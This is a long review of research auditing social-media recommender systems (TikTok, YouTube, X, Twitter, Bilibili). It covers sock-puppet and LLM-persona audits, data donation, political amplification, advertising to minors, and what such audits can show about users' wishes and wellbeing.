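In the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues, accounts that started with US politics and later also liked cooking videos still received a large share of political videos. Another 32 accounts watched and liked 25 cooking videos before 25 videos on their polarizing topic. About 70% of the videos in their feeds soon matched their interests, but almost all of these were about cooking. Only the US politics accounts received even a small number of videos on their polarizing topic. After three days the researchers trained the accounts on 25 more polarizing videos, but this had minimal effect.

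US politics either filled most of an account's TikTok feed or nearly disappeared from it, depending on what the account had watched on its first day. Anyone claiming that TikTok "promotes" or "suppresses" politics would need to specify that first-day viewing.

Pecher and colleagues also checked whether recommendations drifted from one side of an issue to the other. Accounts trained on one side of US politics received mostly videos from that side and only occasional ones from the other, and the mix did not shift over time. Accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos saw an average of two vaccine videos in 15 days, too few to support any conclusion. Earlier audits had found that TikTok pushed accounts to the right, including some that began with left-leaning videos. The disagreement is hard to explain because the platform, the news and the methods had all changed by the time of the newer audit.

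This audit does compare feeds with preferences, but only with preferences that researchers assigned and signalled through likes. It contains no evidence about wellbeing.

### Advertising to minors

Article 28(2) of the DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. But under the act, content is an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so an influencer's paid endorsement doesn't count if the money goes to the influencer.

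In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) paired TikTok accounts with registered ages of 16 or 17 with accounts registered as 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender, interest and German location, and ran for the same hour each day for ten days in December 2025. The researchers ran four pairs but discarded the one interested in politics because their software struggled to label its videos, many of which were AI-generated satire or about Pakistani politics. The remaining six accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which the software classed 1,346 as commercial. Its classification of advertisement types agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time.

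A high share of beauty advertisements in a beauty fan's feed may only mean that TikTok is full of them. Solarova and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline:

profiling effect = share of the account's advertisements that match its interest − share on that topic among advertisements shown to accounts of the same age group with other interests

The table separates formal advertisements, which the DSA covers, from other commercial videos, nearly all of which carried no label.

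| Account | Formal ads that match | Other commercial videos that match | Baseline for other commercial videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 (92%) | 6% |
| Fitness, 17 | 0 of 0 | 40 of 45 (89%) | 5% |
| Gaming, 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0% |
| Beauty, 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 (64%) | 4% |
| Fitness, 20 | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 (92%) | 25% |
| Gaming, 21 | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 (88%) | 1% |

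TikTok showed 28 formal advertisements to the accounts posing as minors and 515 to those posing as adults, so it does seem to limit how much formal advertising minors see. Solarova and colleagues also conclude that these advertisements were not profiled for minors, but 28 advertisements are too few to establish that. For other commercial videos, the profiling effect for minors was 84 to 93 percentage points.

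These differences are very large, but each row is a single account. The significance tests treat every advertisement as an independent draw, although the advertisements in each row come from one account's feed and history. The design also can't distinguish ad targeting from ordinary recommendation. The beauty accounts watched, liked and bookmarked beauty videos, and a feed full of beauty videos will contain beauty promotions even without ad targeting. This distinction may not matter for the legal argument, since the minor sees tailored advertising either way.

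The audit is more relevant to users' interests than most, because it tests a protection that lawmakers created to benefit children. It relies on other research, including work on body image among adolescent girls, for evidence that such advertising harms children.

### YouTube in Kyrgyzstan

*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) began with what a community wanted. In earlier fieldwork with 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, the capital, members of the team had heard parents blame YouTube for their children's preference for Russian. The researchers then ran automated browsers on machines in Kyrgyzstan, listing Kyrgyz as a preferred language and without logging in. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages of 10,741 videos by hand.

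In the first experiment, 232 new browsers in Bishkek and 232 in Kochkor, a village in a region where 0.06% of people are native Russian speakers, opened YouTube's homepage. In both places, Russian and Kyrgyz videos appeared about equally often.

In another experiment, browsers played ten videos of one type and then took eight random steps through YouTube's recommendations. The videos were in Kyrgyz or Russian and made for children or adults, with 41 to 47 browsers for each of the four types. Browsers that played Russian children's videos or Kyrgyz adult videos kept getting recommendations mostly in the same language. Those that played Kyrgyz children's videos at first got more Kyrgyz recommendations than any other kind. But by the eighth step, the odds that a recommendation was in English were 1.75 times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz, and wordless videos were also more common than Kyrgyz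 ones.

Browsers with Kyrgyz adult histories also clicked at random and did not drift away from Kyrgyz, so random clicking alone doesn't explain the drift. YouTube had not run out of Kyrgyz children's videos either, since two channels alone offered more than 1,300 hours. English and wordless cartoons may still be far more numerous or popular, and the audit doesn't identify the mechanism. Watching Kyrgyz adult videos before the children's videos, as might happen on a phone that a parent shares with a child, was a partial remedy that kept Kyrgyz ahead of Russian and English throughout.

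This is direct evidence that recommendations departed from a signalled preference and from what parents wanted. But the children in the fieldwork preferred Russian, and 70 of the 74 videos researchers saw them watch were in Russian. In these families, a feed that followed the children's wishes would go against their parents' wishes.

### Repeating the TikTok audits

If an audit's findings change every few months, a regulator can't use them to check whether a platform has improved. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tested whether findings last by repeating two audits of how TikTok personalizes its feed, one by Boeker and Urman (2022) and the other *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*. Repeating them took about nine person-months. In each scenario, one account performed an action, such as liking certain videos, and a control account did not, over four sessions of up to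 250 videos.

| Question | Earlier audits | Repeat in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does location change the feed? | Yes | Yes |
| How many videos match the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |
| Which action changes the feed most? | Following | Watching |
| Does watching more than 75% of a video add much? | No | Yes, if the account watches it four times over |
| How similar are the feeds of identical accounts? | 35% | 10% |

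The first two findings held and the other three did not. TikTok may have changed its recommender, but Mosnar and colleagues found several other possible explanations.

Some of the problems with reproducing the results came from the original studies. One study's published code was incomplete, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. Without the videos that the original accounts saw, nobody can tell a change in the algorithm from a change in what people post. One earlier design also had accounts watch a smaller fraction of each video they were supposed to like than of other videos, which could explain why longer viewing had seemed not to matter.

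The platform had changed as well, and the sports event that the original accounts had followed was long over. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream. TikTok changed its page structure several times during the repeat. It also banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

In the repeat, Mosnar and colleagues used data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for genuine accounts that used only TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app appeared normally. If the recommender never registered the follows, the finding that watching matters more is weak evidence of how TikTok treats people who follow creators in the app. Studies from the same institute by Pecher and colleagues and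 by Solarova and colleagues also used the website. Their accounts watched relevant videos in full as well as liking them, so the recommender may have learned mostly from what they watched.

The results also depended on how similarity was measured. By the strict hashtag measure, American feeds were about ten times as similar to one another as to feeds in most other countries. A looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, put similarity at about 65% across countries and 80–90% among American accounts.

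All of this concerns how TikTok composes its feed. Neither the original audits nor the repeat tested whether personalization serves users.

### When the method decides the result

Some audits of YouTube find that it leads viewers to extreme videos, while others find that it leads them to the mainstream. Chandio and colleagues investigated why these audits disagree. They trained sock puppets on 32 videos, either popular ones or obscure ones from fringe communities, then had them watch one starting video and follow recommendations for ten steps. For each change of method, the researchers compared the difference it made with the difference between identical set-ups.

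The starting video affected recommendations more than the 32 training videos watched before it. Replacing the starting video changed the average views of recommended videos by 1.5 to 2.9 million beyond the normal variation, while replacing all the training videos changed the average by 0.8 to 1.8 million. An auditor may therefore attribute a result to a sock puppet's viewing history when the starting video caused most of it.

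The results also varied with depth in the recommendation trail. Videos recommended at the first step averaged 13.7 million views, while those at the tenth averaged 6.0 million and came from a narrower range of channels. Two auditors could therefore study the same recommender and report that YouTube favours popular videos or that it leads to obscure ones, depending on how far they followed the trail. Like the earlier findings, these describe which videos were recommended and don't measure what a viewer wanted.

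Chandio and colleagues suggest that such choices may explain why the audit by Haroon and colleagues and one by Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) reached opposite conclusions about YouTube's political lean. The two audits used different starting videos, watched different amounts of each video and maintained their accounts' histories differently. The experiments support only some of these explanations. Starting videos and clearing an account's history had clear effects, but watching only part of each video made no significant difference, and neither did logging in rather than relying on browser cookies.

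Chandio and colleagues recommend these last two shortcuts to auditors who want to save money. But their test had only four sets of recommendations per setting, so it could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of watching half of each video instead of a quarter ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views, which includes effects larger than the effect of replacing all the training videos.

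## Do the findings hold when the accounts behave like real people?

Critics of scripted audits object mainly to accounts that accept every recommendation. Real viewers see dozens of suggestions and ignore nearly all of them, and many reach videos through a subscription or a link on another website. If no real viewer would follow a chain of recommendations to its end, the extreme videos found there are weak evidence of what happens to viewers.

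Studies of real browsing records support this objection. They find that extreme videos are rare in long viewing sessions driven by recommendations, and that viewers often reach such videos from other websites. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Ribeiro and colleagues contrast these studies with audits in which recommendations led automated accounts towards extreme content. They ask why, if the recommender favours such content, it doesn't drive people to consume it.

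### The amplification paradox

They answer with a small simulation of 600 users, ordered from most left-wing to most right-wing, and 600 items: 75 Far Left, 125 Left, 200 Centre, 125 Right and 75 Far Right. Each user gets some utility from each item, but only a few users at either end get much from the two extreme topics.

The recommender knows nothing about utility or politics, only who consumed what. To serve a user, it finds the ten others with the most similar records and gives each item a score:

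score = total similarity of the neighbours who consumed the item / total similarity of all ten neighbours

If a user had two neighbours, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, an item that only the closer one had consumed would score 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The user receives 20 recommendations and picks one, which changes the user's record and therefore the next set of neighbours.

Ribeiro and colleagues first had every user build up a record over about 60 rounds by choosing items in proportion to their utility. They then took one user at a time, replaced that user's record with a single item, and had the user choose in one of two ways.

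Some accounts chose items at random, as in many scripted audits. Wherever they started, they saw more and more of the extreme topics. For those that started with a Far Right item, the Far Right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. Far Right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the skew is real but modest.

Other users chose items according to utility. When they started with a Centre item, they rarely saw or chose extreme items. Ribeiro and colleagues compared what these users consumed with what they would have picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender. From every starting point, users consumed extreme topics no more than they would have without the recommender, and on average they consumed them less. The same recommender therefore amplifies extreme content for accounts that click blindly but, on average, reduces it for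 users who choose by utility.

Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that the two bodies of research can both be right, but not that YouTube works this way. They tried only one set of parameters. The users' tastes in the model also never change, so it can't represent someone who gradually adopts a new ideology because of recommendations.

The reduction also doesn't mean that the recommender serves everyone well. The effect depends on how niche a topic is, not how extreme, so it could equally affect videos about Japanese carpentry. A carpentry enthusiast who gets fewer of these videos than they would choose for themselves has a legitimate complaint, and a Far Right enthusiast has the same one.

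### Replaying a real person's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used real people's viewing choices to audit YouTube in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022, using desktop browsing records from a panel run by the market-research company Nielsen. Of these histories, 32 were centrist and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right content. People who watch far-right content are rare, and few would volunteer for an experiment.

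For each history, four logged-in accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then went on to the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule: the top suggestion beside the video, a random one of the top 30 beside the video, or a random one of the top 15 on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by the politics of its channel, with positive scores for the right, and calculated:

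preference = score of what the person watched − score of what the rule-following account watched

A positive result means that the recommendations alone led to videos that were less right-wing than those on the person's own path. If recommendations were pulling people to the right against their inclinations, the result would be negative.

The difference was small for centrist viewers. It was positive for far-right viewers and grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each additional far-right video among the first 60, so 20 more of them added roughly half to three-quarters of a standard deviation in channel scores. The homepage was the most moderate source of recommendations. An additional experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

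The gap also stayed nearly constant over the 60 steps, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no sign that the paths on YouTube in 2023 became more extreme. The simulated recommender of Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, showed blind clickers more extreme items as they went on.

A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's interests change. Accounts watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right user's history, then switched to videos from a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the suggestions beside the video looked like a centrist's. The homepage became neutral on average after a similar number, but it still offered a few far-right videos after 90. It also adjusted more slowly for accounts with the longer far-right history. Someone who no longer wants far-right videos would therefore keep seeing some on the homepage for a while.

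These results are strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 were taking heavy far-right viewers further right than they went by themselves. They can't show whether it did so earlier. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and says this cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Nobody outside the company can test the old version. The panel also leaves out phones, and the accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

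A deeper difficulty is that the real person's path includes clicks on recommendations, and YouTube may have been influencing that person's tastes for years before the record began. If recommendations had helped turn somebody into a heavy far-right viewer, this method would count the outcome as the viewer's own preference. The accounts also still follow recommendations blindly under all three rules. A viewer who always picked the most partisan of 30 suggestions might move further toward partisan videos than any of these accounts did.

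Steering far-right viewers toward less partisan videos doesn't show that the recommender works for its users, because we can't tell from viewing records whether those viewers would, on reflection, welcome the change.

### An audit with a known answer

Outsiders don't know what a real platform's recommender optimizes for, so they can't easily tell how far an unrealistic account has distorted a result. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoid this problem by simulating a platform and choosing its ranking objective themselves. It ranks posts by the predicted probability of a like plus that of a retweet. They could then vary the simulated accounts and see what an auditor would conclude.

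When an account follows few others, its chronological feed contains older tweets, which makes it more like the engagement-ranked feed. The recommender also has fewer tweets to choose from. Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts and a third follow more than 1,000, but the sock puppets in one earlier audit followed 55 to 59. An audit like this probably understates how much the ranking changes a normal user's feed.

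Short sessions have the opposite effect:

| Tweets read per session | Median age, chronological | Median age, engagement-ranked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 minutes | 269 minutes | 11 |
| 50 | 67 minutes | 271 minutes | 4 |

Someone who keeps scrolling through a chronological feed reaches older tweets, so the feed becomes more like one ranked by engagement. The two also become more alike in the variety of their authors. Ranking by engagement reduced a measure of this variety by 40% in the first ten tweets, but by 30% in sessions of realistic length. The volunteers whose data Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used read a median of 30 tweets per session on a computer.

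In these tests, unrealistic accounts changed the size of the difference more than its direction. An auditor who used short follow lists and short sessions might get a roughly correct figure, because the two errors would partly cancel. But the simulation included no posts from outside the follow network, and it treated each session as independent, so it can't show how an account's reactions to one feed affect the next. Scripted accounts differ most from people in this respect.

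### Agents with personas on X

Morosini and colleagues tried to make those reactions more lifelike by using a language model, GPT-4o, to choose each account's actions. They wrote 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning, based on US census data and nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. One persona is a white Hispanic man in Nevada, aged 30 to 49, with a high-school education and the politics of a "Faith and Flag Conservative".

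The researchers planned to run 80 accounts per persona, or 1,120 in total, on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Because many accounts failed verification when the researchers created them, only 826 ran, for a median of 12 days each. They still recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

Each account began by choosing whom to follow from X's suggestions. It then had eight sessions a day, each about ten minutes long, half on the algorithmic "For You" feed and half on the "Following" feed, which was chronological at the time. For each post, the model received the persona and the post, and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

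This design also addresses a problem that affects real users and scripted accounts alike. If a 55-year-old and a 25-year-old get different feeds, X may be responding to their birth dates or to the different things they click on. Morosini and colleagues separate the two by keeping the persona in the model's instructions fixed while changing the profile that X sees. The quantity they estimate is:

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

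Here π is the persona's way of behaving, S is the visible signal, such as an age of 55 (s₁) or 25 (s₀), and Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts. E is the average over many accounts, and Δ is the average change in the feed when the same behaviour comes with a different profile. The plan gave 20 of each persona's 80 accounts a profile that matched the persona, and gave three other groups of 20 profiles that differed from it in location, age or gender.

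#### What the two feeds contained

Before turning to the profiles, Morosini and colleagues compared the two feeds using the amplification ratio. "High-reach" means the author had more followers than the median author in the sample.

| Content | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
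| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| High-reach | 64.5% | +3.4% | −11.0% | +38.4% |

Across all personas, the figures for left-leaning and high-reach posts are compatible with no effect. The algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning posts about equally for left-leaning and right-leaning personas, which is hard to explain as personalization to political taste. Right-leaning personas also saw fewer left-leaning posts. Toxic posts became much more common only for left-leaning personas.

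For left-leaning personas, the algorithmic feed had more toxic posts and more posts from the right. This doesn't establish that the feed went against users' wishes, because personas have no preferences. Real people on the left may have differed over whether they wanted to follow what the winners were saying in the weeks after the election. The published intervals may also understate the statistical uncertainty, because they rest on resampling only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas.

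The accounts also found the people they followed through X's suggestions, so the chronological baseline may carry over any political lean in those suggestions.

#### Age, gender and location

Changing the profile had little effect on average. Morosini and colleagues tested whether age, gender and location changed the percentage-point difference between the two feeds for six kinds of content. Of the 18 average effects they estimated, two were significant at the 5% level. Showing an older age increased the extra toxic content in the algorithmic feed by 0.8 points, and a more urban location reduced the extra polarizing content by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

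An average effect of zero can hide effects that cancel out. If an older profile adds two points of political content for one persona and removes two for another, the average is zero although X responds to age in both cases. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated 252 separate effects, one for each combination of persona, signal and kind of content. They found 26 significant effects, when about 13 would be expected by chance alone. For each of the six kinds of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. The evidence was strongest for left-leaning posts, mainly because of changes in gender and location.

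This is reasonable evidence that X's response to a profile depends on the user's other apparent characteristics. It is weak evidence about any particular persona, because the groups averaged only about 15 accounts, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. An audit that averages over all users could miss discrimination against some of them.

#### How the agents behaved

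The agents were far more active than people are. They liked 5.8% of posts, while the volunteers in *Auditing the audits* liked about 0.5% of the tweets they saw. The agents read the replies to 57% of posts and ignored 37%. They followed an author only 13 times in about 243,000 decisions.

The instructions encouraged some of this activity by telling the model to react to at least one post in five, so that X would have something to learn from. The model couldn't have applied this rule literally, because it judged each post separately, with no memory of earlier ones. It reacted to 63% of posts, about three times the required minimum. The instruction may have made the model more likely to react in general, but the study didn't test the model without it.

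Because the agent has no memory, it also treats the forty-first post about the same senator as if it were the first, while a person may be bored by then. X may use time spent on a post as a sign of interest, but the agent's time depended on how long the model took to answer.

Frequent reply-reading could have influenced the results. The instructions described it as something to do when curious about what others think, and a left-leaning persona may well be curious about the replies to an outrageous right-wing post. If X treated reading the replies as a sign of interest, it would have shown the agents more such posts, and the agents would have helped create the toxicity they recorded. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the model's habits could affect the amplification figures in this way.

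The agents' habits probably didn't produce most of the overall skew, because posts were already being amplified on the accounts' first day, when X had little behaviour to learn from. That day, amplification was 38% for toxic posts, 30% for right-leaning posts and 48% for polarizing posts. The figure for polarizing posts was higher than in the period as a whole. The agents' habits could still explain part of the contrast between left-leaning and right-leaning personas, for which the study gives no day-by-day figures.

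Unrealistic behavior is less of a problem for the comparisons between profiles, because all of a persona's accounts shared the same odd habits. Anything these habits simply added to the feed cancels out when one group's results are subtracted from another's. However, X might respond to age differently for an account that opens the replies to every second post than for one that only scrolls. All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on profiles when an account has no long history.

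### Do language models choose as people do?

Morosini and colleagues argue that their method only needs agents that behave consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalization, not agents that closely imitate people. Claims about what real users see require closer imitation. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) argues that researchers must test how closely agents can mimic people, and under which conditions, before relying on simulations that use them.

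Some audits avoid the problem by giving the model a narrower task. In the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues, GPT-4.1 used each video's description and audio transcript to classify whether the video matched the account's assigned topic and side. The account then followed a fixed rule. It watched matching videos in full, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped everything else. Real people don't behave this way, but readers know exactly which behaviour produced the results.

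Timmers, Vande Kerckhove and Dessain (2026), in *TRACE*, had the model choose which YouTube videos to watch. They ran 100 agents for each of three personas: pro-Israel, pro-Palestine and neutral. All the agents watched the same 15 introductory videos and then picked 50 more from the recommendations. Choices fitted the persona 94% of the time for the pro-Israel agents, 93% for the pro-Palestine agents and 65% for the neutral ones. The software can also run agents that choose at random, which helps to separate the effect of a persona's choices from that of the recommender. Timmers and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of the software and draw no conclusions about YouTube's politics.

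An agent's choices may fit its written persona and still differ from a real person's. Demolin (2026) tested this in *L'Illusion du Jumeau Numérique*, a master's thesis that used the same software. Thirty-four people each chose five videos in a replica of YouTube, and a language-model agent given a description of each person chose from the same lists. The agent picked the same video as the person 14.7% of the time. Random choice would have matched about 8% of the time, but always taking the top video would have matched 14.1%, almost as often as the agent did.

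An exact match is a demanding test, since people might not repeat their own choices if they saw the same list again. The agents' lack of variety is more worrying. They kept returning to a small set of channels, with a diversity score of 0.58 against 0.79 for the people. YouTube may respond to such narrow viewing with a narrow feed, and the auditor then can't tell whether the recommender or the agent created the filter bubble. Demolin calls this a bias of the probe and suggests treating such agents as simulations of an extreme case rather than as digital twins of users.

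More realistic agents don't solve the problem of what to measure. In *AuditAgent*, Su, Chen and colleagues describe a system whose agents learn to use an app by imitating a person's taps and swipes. The system reports a filter bubble when the share of recommendations on an agent's favourite topics rises by more than a set amount after the agent has consumed content on those topics. By that standard, a recommender that offers more recipes to a keen cook could be reported as creating a filter bubble, however realistically the agent behaves.

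Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, trained agents on recordings of two people using short-video apps, 1,719 videos in all. The agents used each video's frames and sound to predict how long the person would watch. For one person, training cut the average error from 6.7 seconds to 5.1, which is still large for someone who watched each video for 7.8 seconds on average. For the other, the average error stayed at 19.1 seconds, although the relative error fell.

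When these agents ran on new accounts on the Chinese platform Bilibili, the variety of recommended categories fell by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other over 800 videos. The agents imitated only two people, and did so imperfectly, so this is weak evidence about Bilibili's users in general. The experiment gives better evidence about what makes an agent realistic. For the person whose viewing times were easier to predict, removing the written persona increased the relative error by less than 3%, while removing the training on recorded behaviour increased it by 88%.

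## What does data donated by real users add?

The agents on Bilibili learned to scroll from recordings of two people. With data donation, auditors study real users' records instead, so they don't have to guess how a person would have behaved, but they can't control what the users do.

### What arrives and what doesn't

Many donations rely on a legal right. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and the company has a month to reply. Users can then give the file to researchers. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compared the files that three platforms provided in late 2024.

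| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period the viewing history covers | About six months | Two weeks at most | Lifetime of the account |
| Link to each item viewed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marks advertisements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes | Yes | Yes | Only in the separate Google file |
| Interests the platform has inferred | Yes | Yes | No |
| Daily time spent | No | No | No |

None of the files gives the reasons for showing an advertisement, and the fields that Karnam and colleagues list include no ranking scores.

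TikTok's viewing history lists a link to each video and the time it started. Researchers have to infer viewing time from the gap before the next video, and they treat long gaps as breaks. The history doesn't distinguish videos TikTok recommended from those the user searched for. It also omits "not interested" choices, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025), so an auditor can't use it to check whether TikTok respects them.

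Donated data can leave out items that the platform showed but the user didn't open, and this gap is bigger on some platforms than on others. On TikTok, each video fills the screen and starts playing, so the viewing history is close to a list of what the user saw. YouTube's homepage shows many videos to choose from, but YouTube's export lists only the ones the user watched. If someone ignores 19 conspiracy videos on the homepage and watches a cooking video, the export will list only the cooking video.

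Browser extensions fill this gap by recording posts as the page displays them, including those the user scrolls past. The extension in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment that changed volunteers' feeds, intercepted the traffic between the browser and the servers of Facebook, X and Reddit. But extensions miss what people see in mobile apps, where most people use social media, and they can't recover anything from before the user installed them.

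Screen capture works on phones. An app records images of the display, and software then identifies the posts in them. This works for every app and includes posts the user never tapped. It misses links and other details that weren't visible, and it also records private messages and anything else on the screen.

With all three channels, the scores and the posts that the recommender considered but rejected stay on the company's servers.

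### What 347 TikTok histories contained

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) uses the donated viewing histories of 347 TikTok users, which contain 9.2 million video views between July 2020 and February 2022. Donors received $5 for their viewing history and up to $11 for other data.

TikTok users who donated their data watched an average of 107 videos on their first day in the data and more than 200 a day after 80 days. They watched about 45% of videos to the end, and this share hardly changed over time. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that TikTok may prioritize time on the app over recommending videos that people will finish. The increase in viewing is weak evidence for this, because only active users with at least three months of history could donate, so the sample excludes people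 who tried TikTok and lost interest.

The results on following are more relevant to users' wishes, because following an account is one of the few ways users can tell TikTok directly what they want. Over 120 days, the average number of accounts that donors followed rose from 40 to 350, but the share of their views that came from those accounts stayed at about 10%. Zannettou and colleagues suspect that TikTok limits videos from followed accounts.

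The donors' behaviour only partly supports the impression that TikTok was overriding their choices. They finished 38–42% of videos from accounts they followed and 44–46% of the rest, yet they liked videos from followed accounts more often. The viewing data therefore suggest that TikTok was right to show so many videos from strangers, while the likes suggest the opposite. The histories can't show which conclusion the donors would have endorsed.

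### How much of the feed reflects earlier behaviour?

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* used the same donations to estimate how many recommendations follow from a user's earlier behaviour. It analysed the first 1,000 videos of 220 donors and counted a video as personalized if it met any of seven conditions. A video counted, for example, if it came from the same creator as one of the previous 50, or if it shared a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end.

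Some matches are coincidences. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the videos between donors, so that each feed became a mixture of other people's. About 20% of the shuffled videos still met a condition, compared with slightly more than 50% in the real feeds. The difference gives the lower end of the paper's estimate that 30% to 50% of videos were personalized.

A rough calculation narrows this range. Suppose that a fraction p of videos is truly personalized and always meets a condition, while the others meet one by chance 20% of the time. Then:

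p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 0.375

This method still depends on hashtags and creators being a good guide to which videos are personalized. If TikTok picks a video because similar users enjoyed it, the method treats that video as unpersonalized unless it shares a hashtag or creator with the user's earlier videos. The first 1,000 videos may also be unusual. When Mosnar and colleagues ran bots that liked videos, TikTok showed them a wide range of material at first and concentrated on their interests only after about 1,000 videos.

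*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* also concludes that liking and following are the main drivers of personalization. The quarter of donors with the most personalized feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the quarter with the least personalized feeds. But this comparison is partly circular, because liking a video makes later videos with the same hashtag count as personalized. People who like a lot of videos would therefore score higher even if TikTok ignored likes.

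### Twitter in volunteers' browsers

In early 2023, a team in Paris audited Twitter with a browser extension called Horus, which recorded the tweets on volunteers' screens. The main analysis covered 463 volunteers, who had learned of the project from newspapers, radio or advertisements on Twitter. The team also used Twitter's data interface to collect the tweets posted by the accounts these volunteers followed, so it could identify which tweets from those accounts Twitter hadn't shown them.

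For any group of tweets, the team calculated:

amplification = (share of the group's tweets that appeared on screen / share of all followed accounts' tweets that appeared on screen − 1) × 100%

If 10% of all tweets by followed accounts reached a volunteer's screen, but 15% of the toxic ones did, toxic tweets were amplified by 50%. Both percentages count only tweets by followed accounts, so the difference can't come from strangers' tweets, which can cause such a difference when auditors compare whole feeds.

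| Tweets by followed accounts | Amplification | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic tweets | +49% | 38% to 61% |
| Authors with fewer than 576 followers | +98% | 35% to 183% |
| Authors who tweet more than ten times a day | −22% | −25% to −18% |
| Far-left authors, for far-left volunteers | +22% | 5% to 43% |
| Centre-right authors, for centre-right volunteers | −24% | −44% to −3% |
| Authors further right, for centre-right volunteers | +88% | 31% to 168% |

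The political results are based on small groups, with 51 far-left volunteers and 33 on the centre-right. Too few far-right users volunteered for the team to analyse them.

These figures are good evidence that Twitter's selection differed from what volunteers had subscribed to, but it's less clear that it went against their wishes. People who follow both a newsroom and an old friend may well want to see most of the friend's rare tweets and few of the newsroom's. Showing toxic tweets is harder to defend this way, but the audit didn't ask volunteers about them.

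The audit also counted tweets that volunteers read on their phones as tweets that Twitter never showed them, which could bias the figures in either direction.

### Newer donations and users' wellbeing

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) collected histories donated by 100 TikTok users and sorted the videos into 100 topics, using a model that processes images and sound. On a typical day, a donor's top five topics took up about half of the viewing time. Over 160 days, the top five took up only 22%, because the favourites kept changing. This counts against the idea that TikTok steadily narrows each feed to a single subject. But part of the difference comes from the method of calculation, because each day's top five are by definition the topics watched most that day.

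Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, combined donated data with questions about harm. They surveyed 1,590 TikTok users with an adapted addiction questionnaire and judged 27% of them highly likely to be addicted. Among the 107 who donated usable data, the highly likely addicted watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 for the least addicted group. Sessions were about equally long in both groups, but the highly likely addicted returned to the app roughly twice as often.

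Even so, when Yang and colleagues trained a model on usage data to identify the donors who were highly likely to be addicted, it found only 46% of them. Viewing records are a poor substitute for asking people how they are doing. The study also can't establish whether TikTok's recommendations made anyone addicted, since people prone to compulsive use may simply use the app more.

The Washington Post collected TikTok histories from about 1,100 users. Its analysis of nearly 900 American donors found that TikTok favoured mental health videos over many other topics, including politics and cats (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). One woman partly credited TikTok with her ADHD diagnosis, which had changed her life for the better, but she could no longer get ADHD videos out of her feed, even by scrolling past them. Her feed clearly departed from what she wanted, and the evidence of what she wanted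 comes from talking to her.

### Who donates and who drops out

Of the 1,590 people in Yang and colleagues' survey, 430 signed up to donate their data, 187 returned with it, and 107 (7% of the original group) had files that the researchers could use. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a higher rate of about 27%, based on a finding that about 80% of people were willing to donate and a third of those succeeded.

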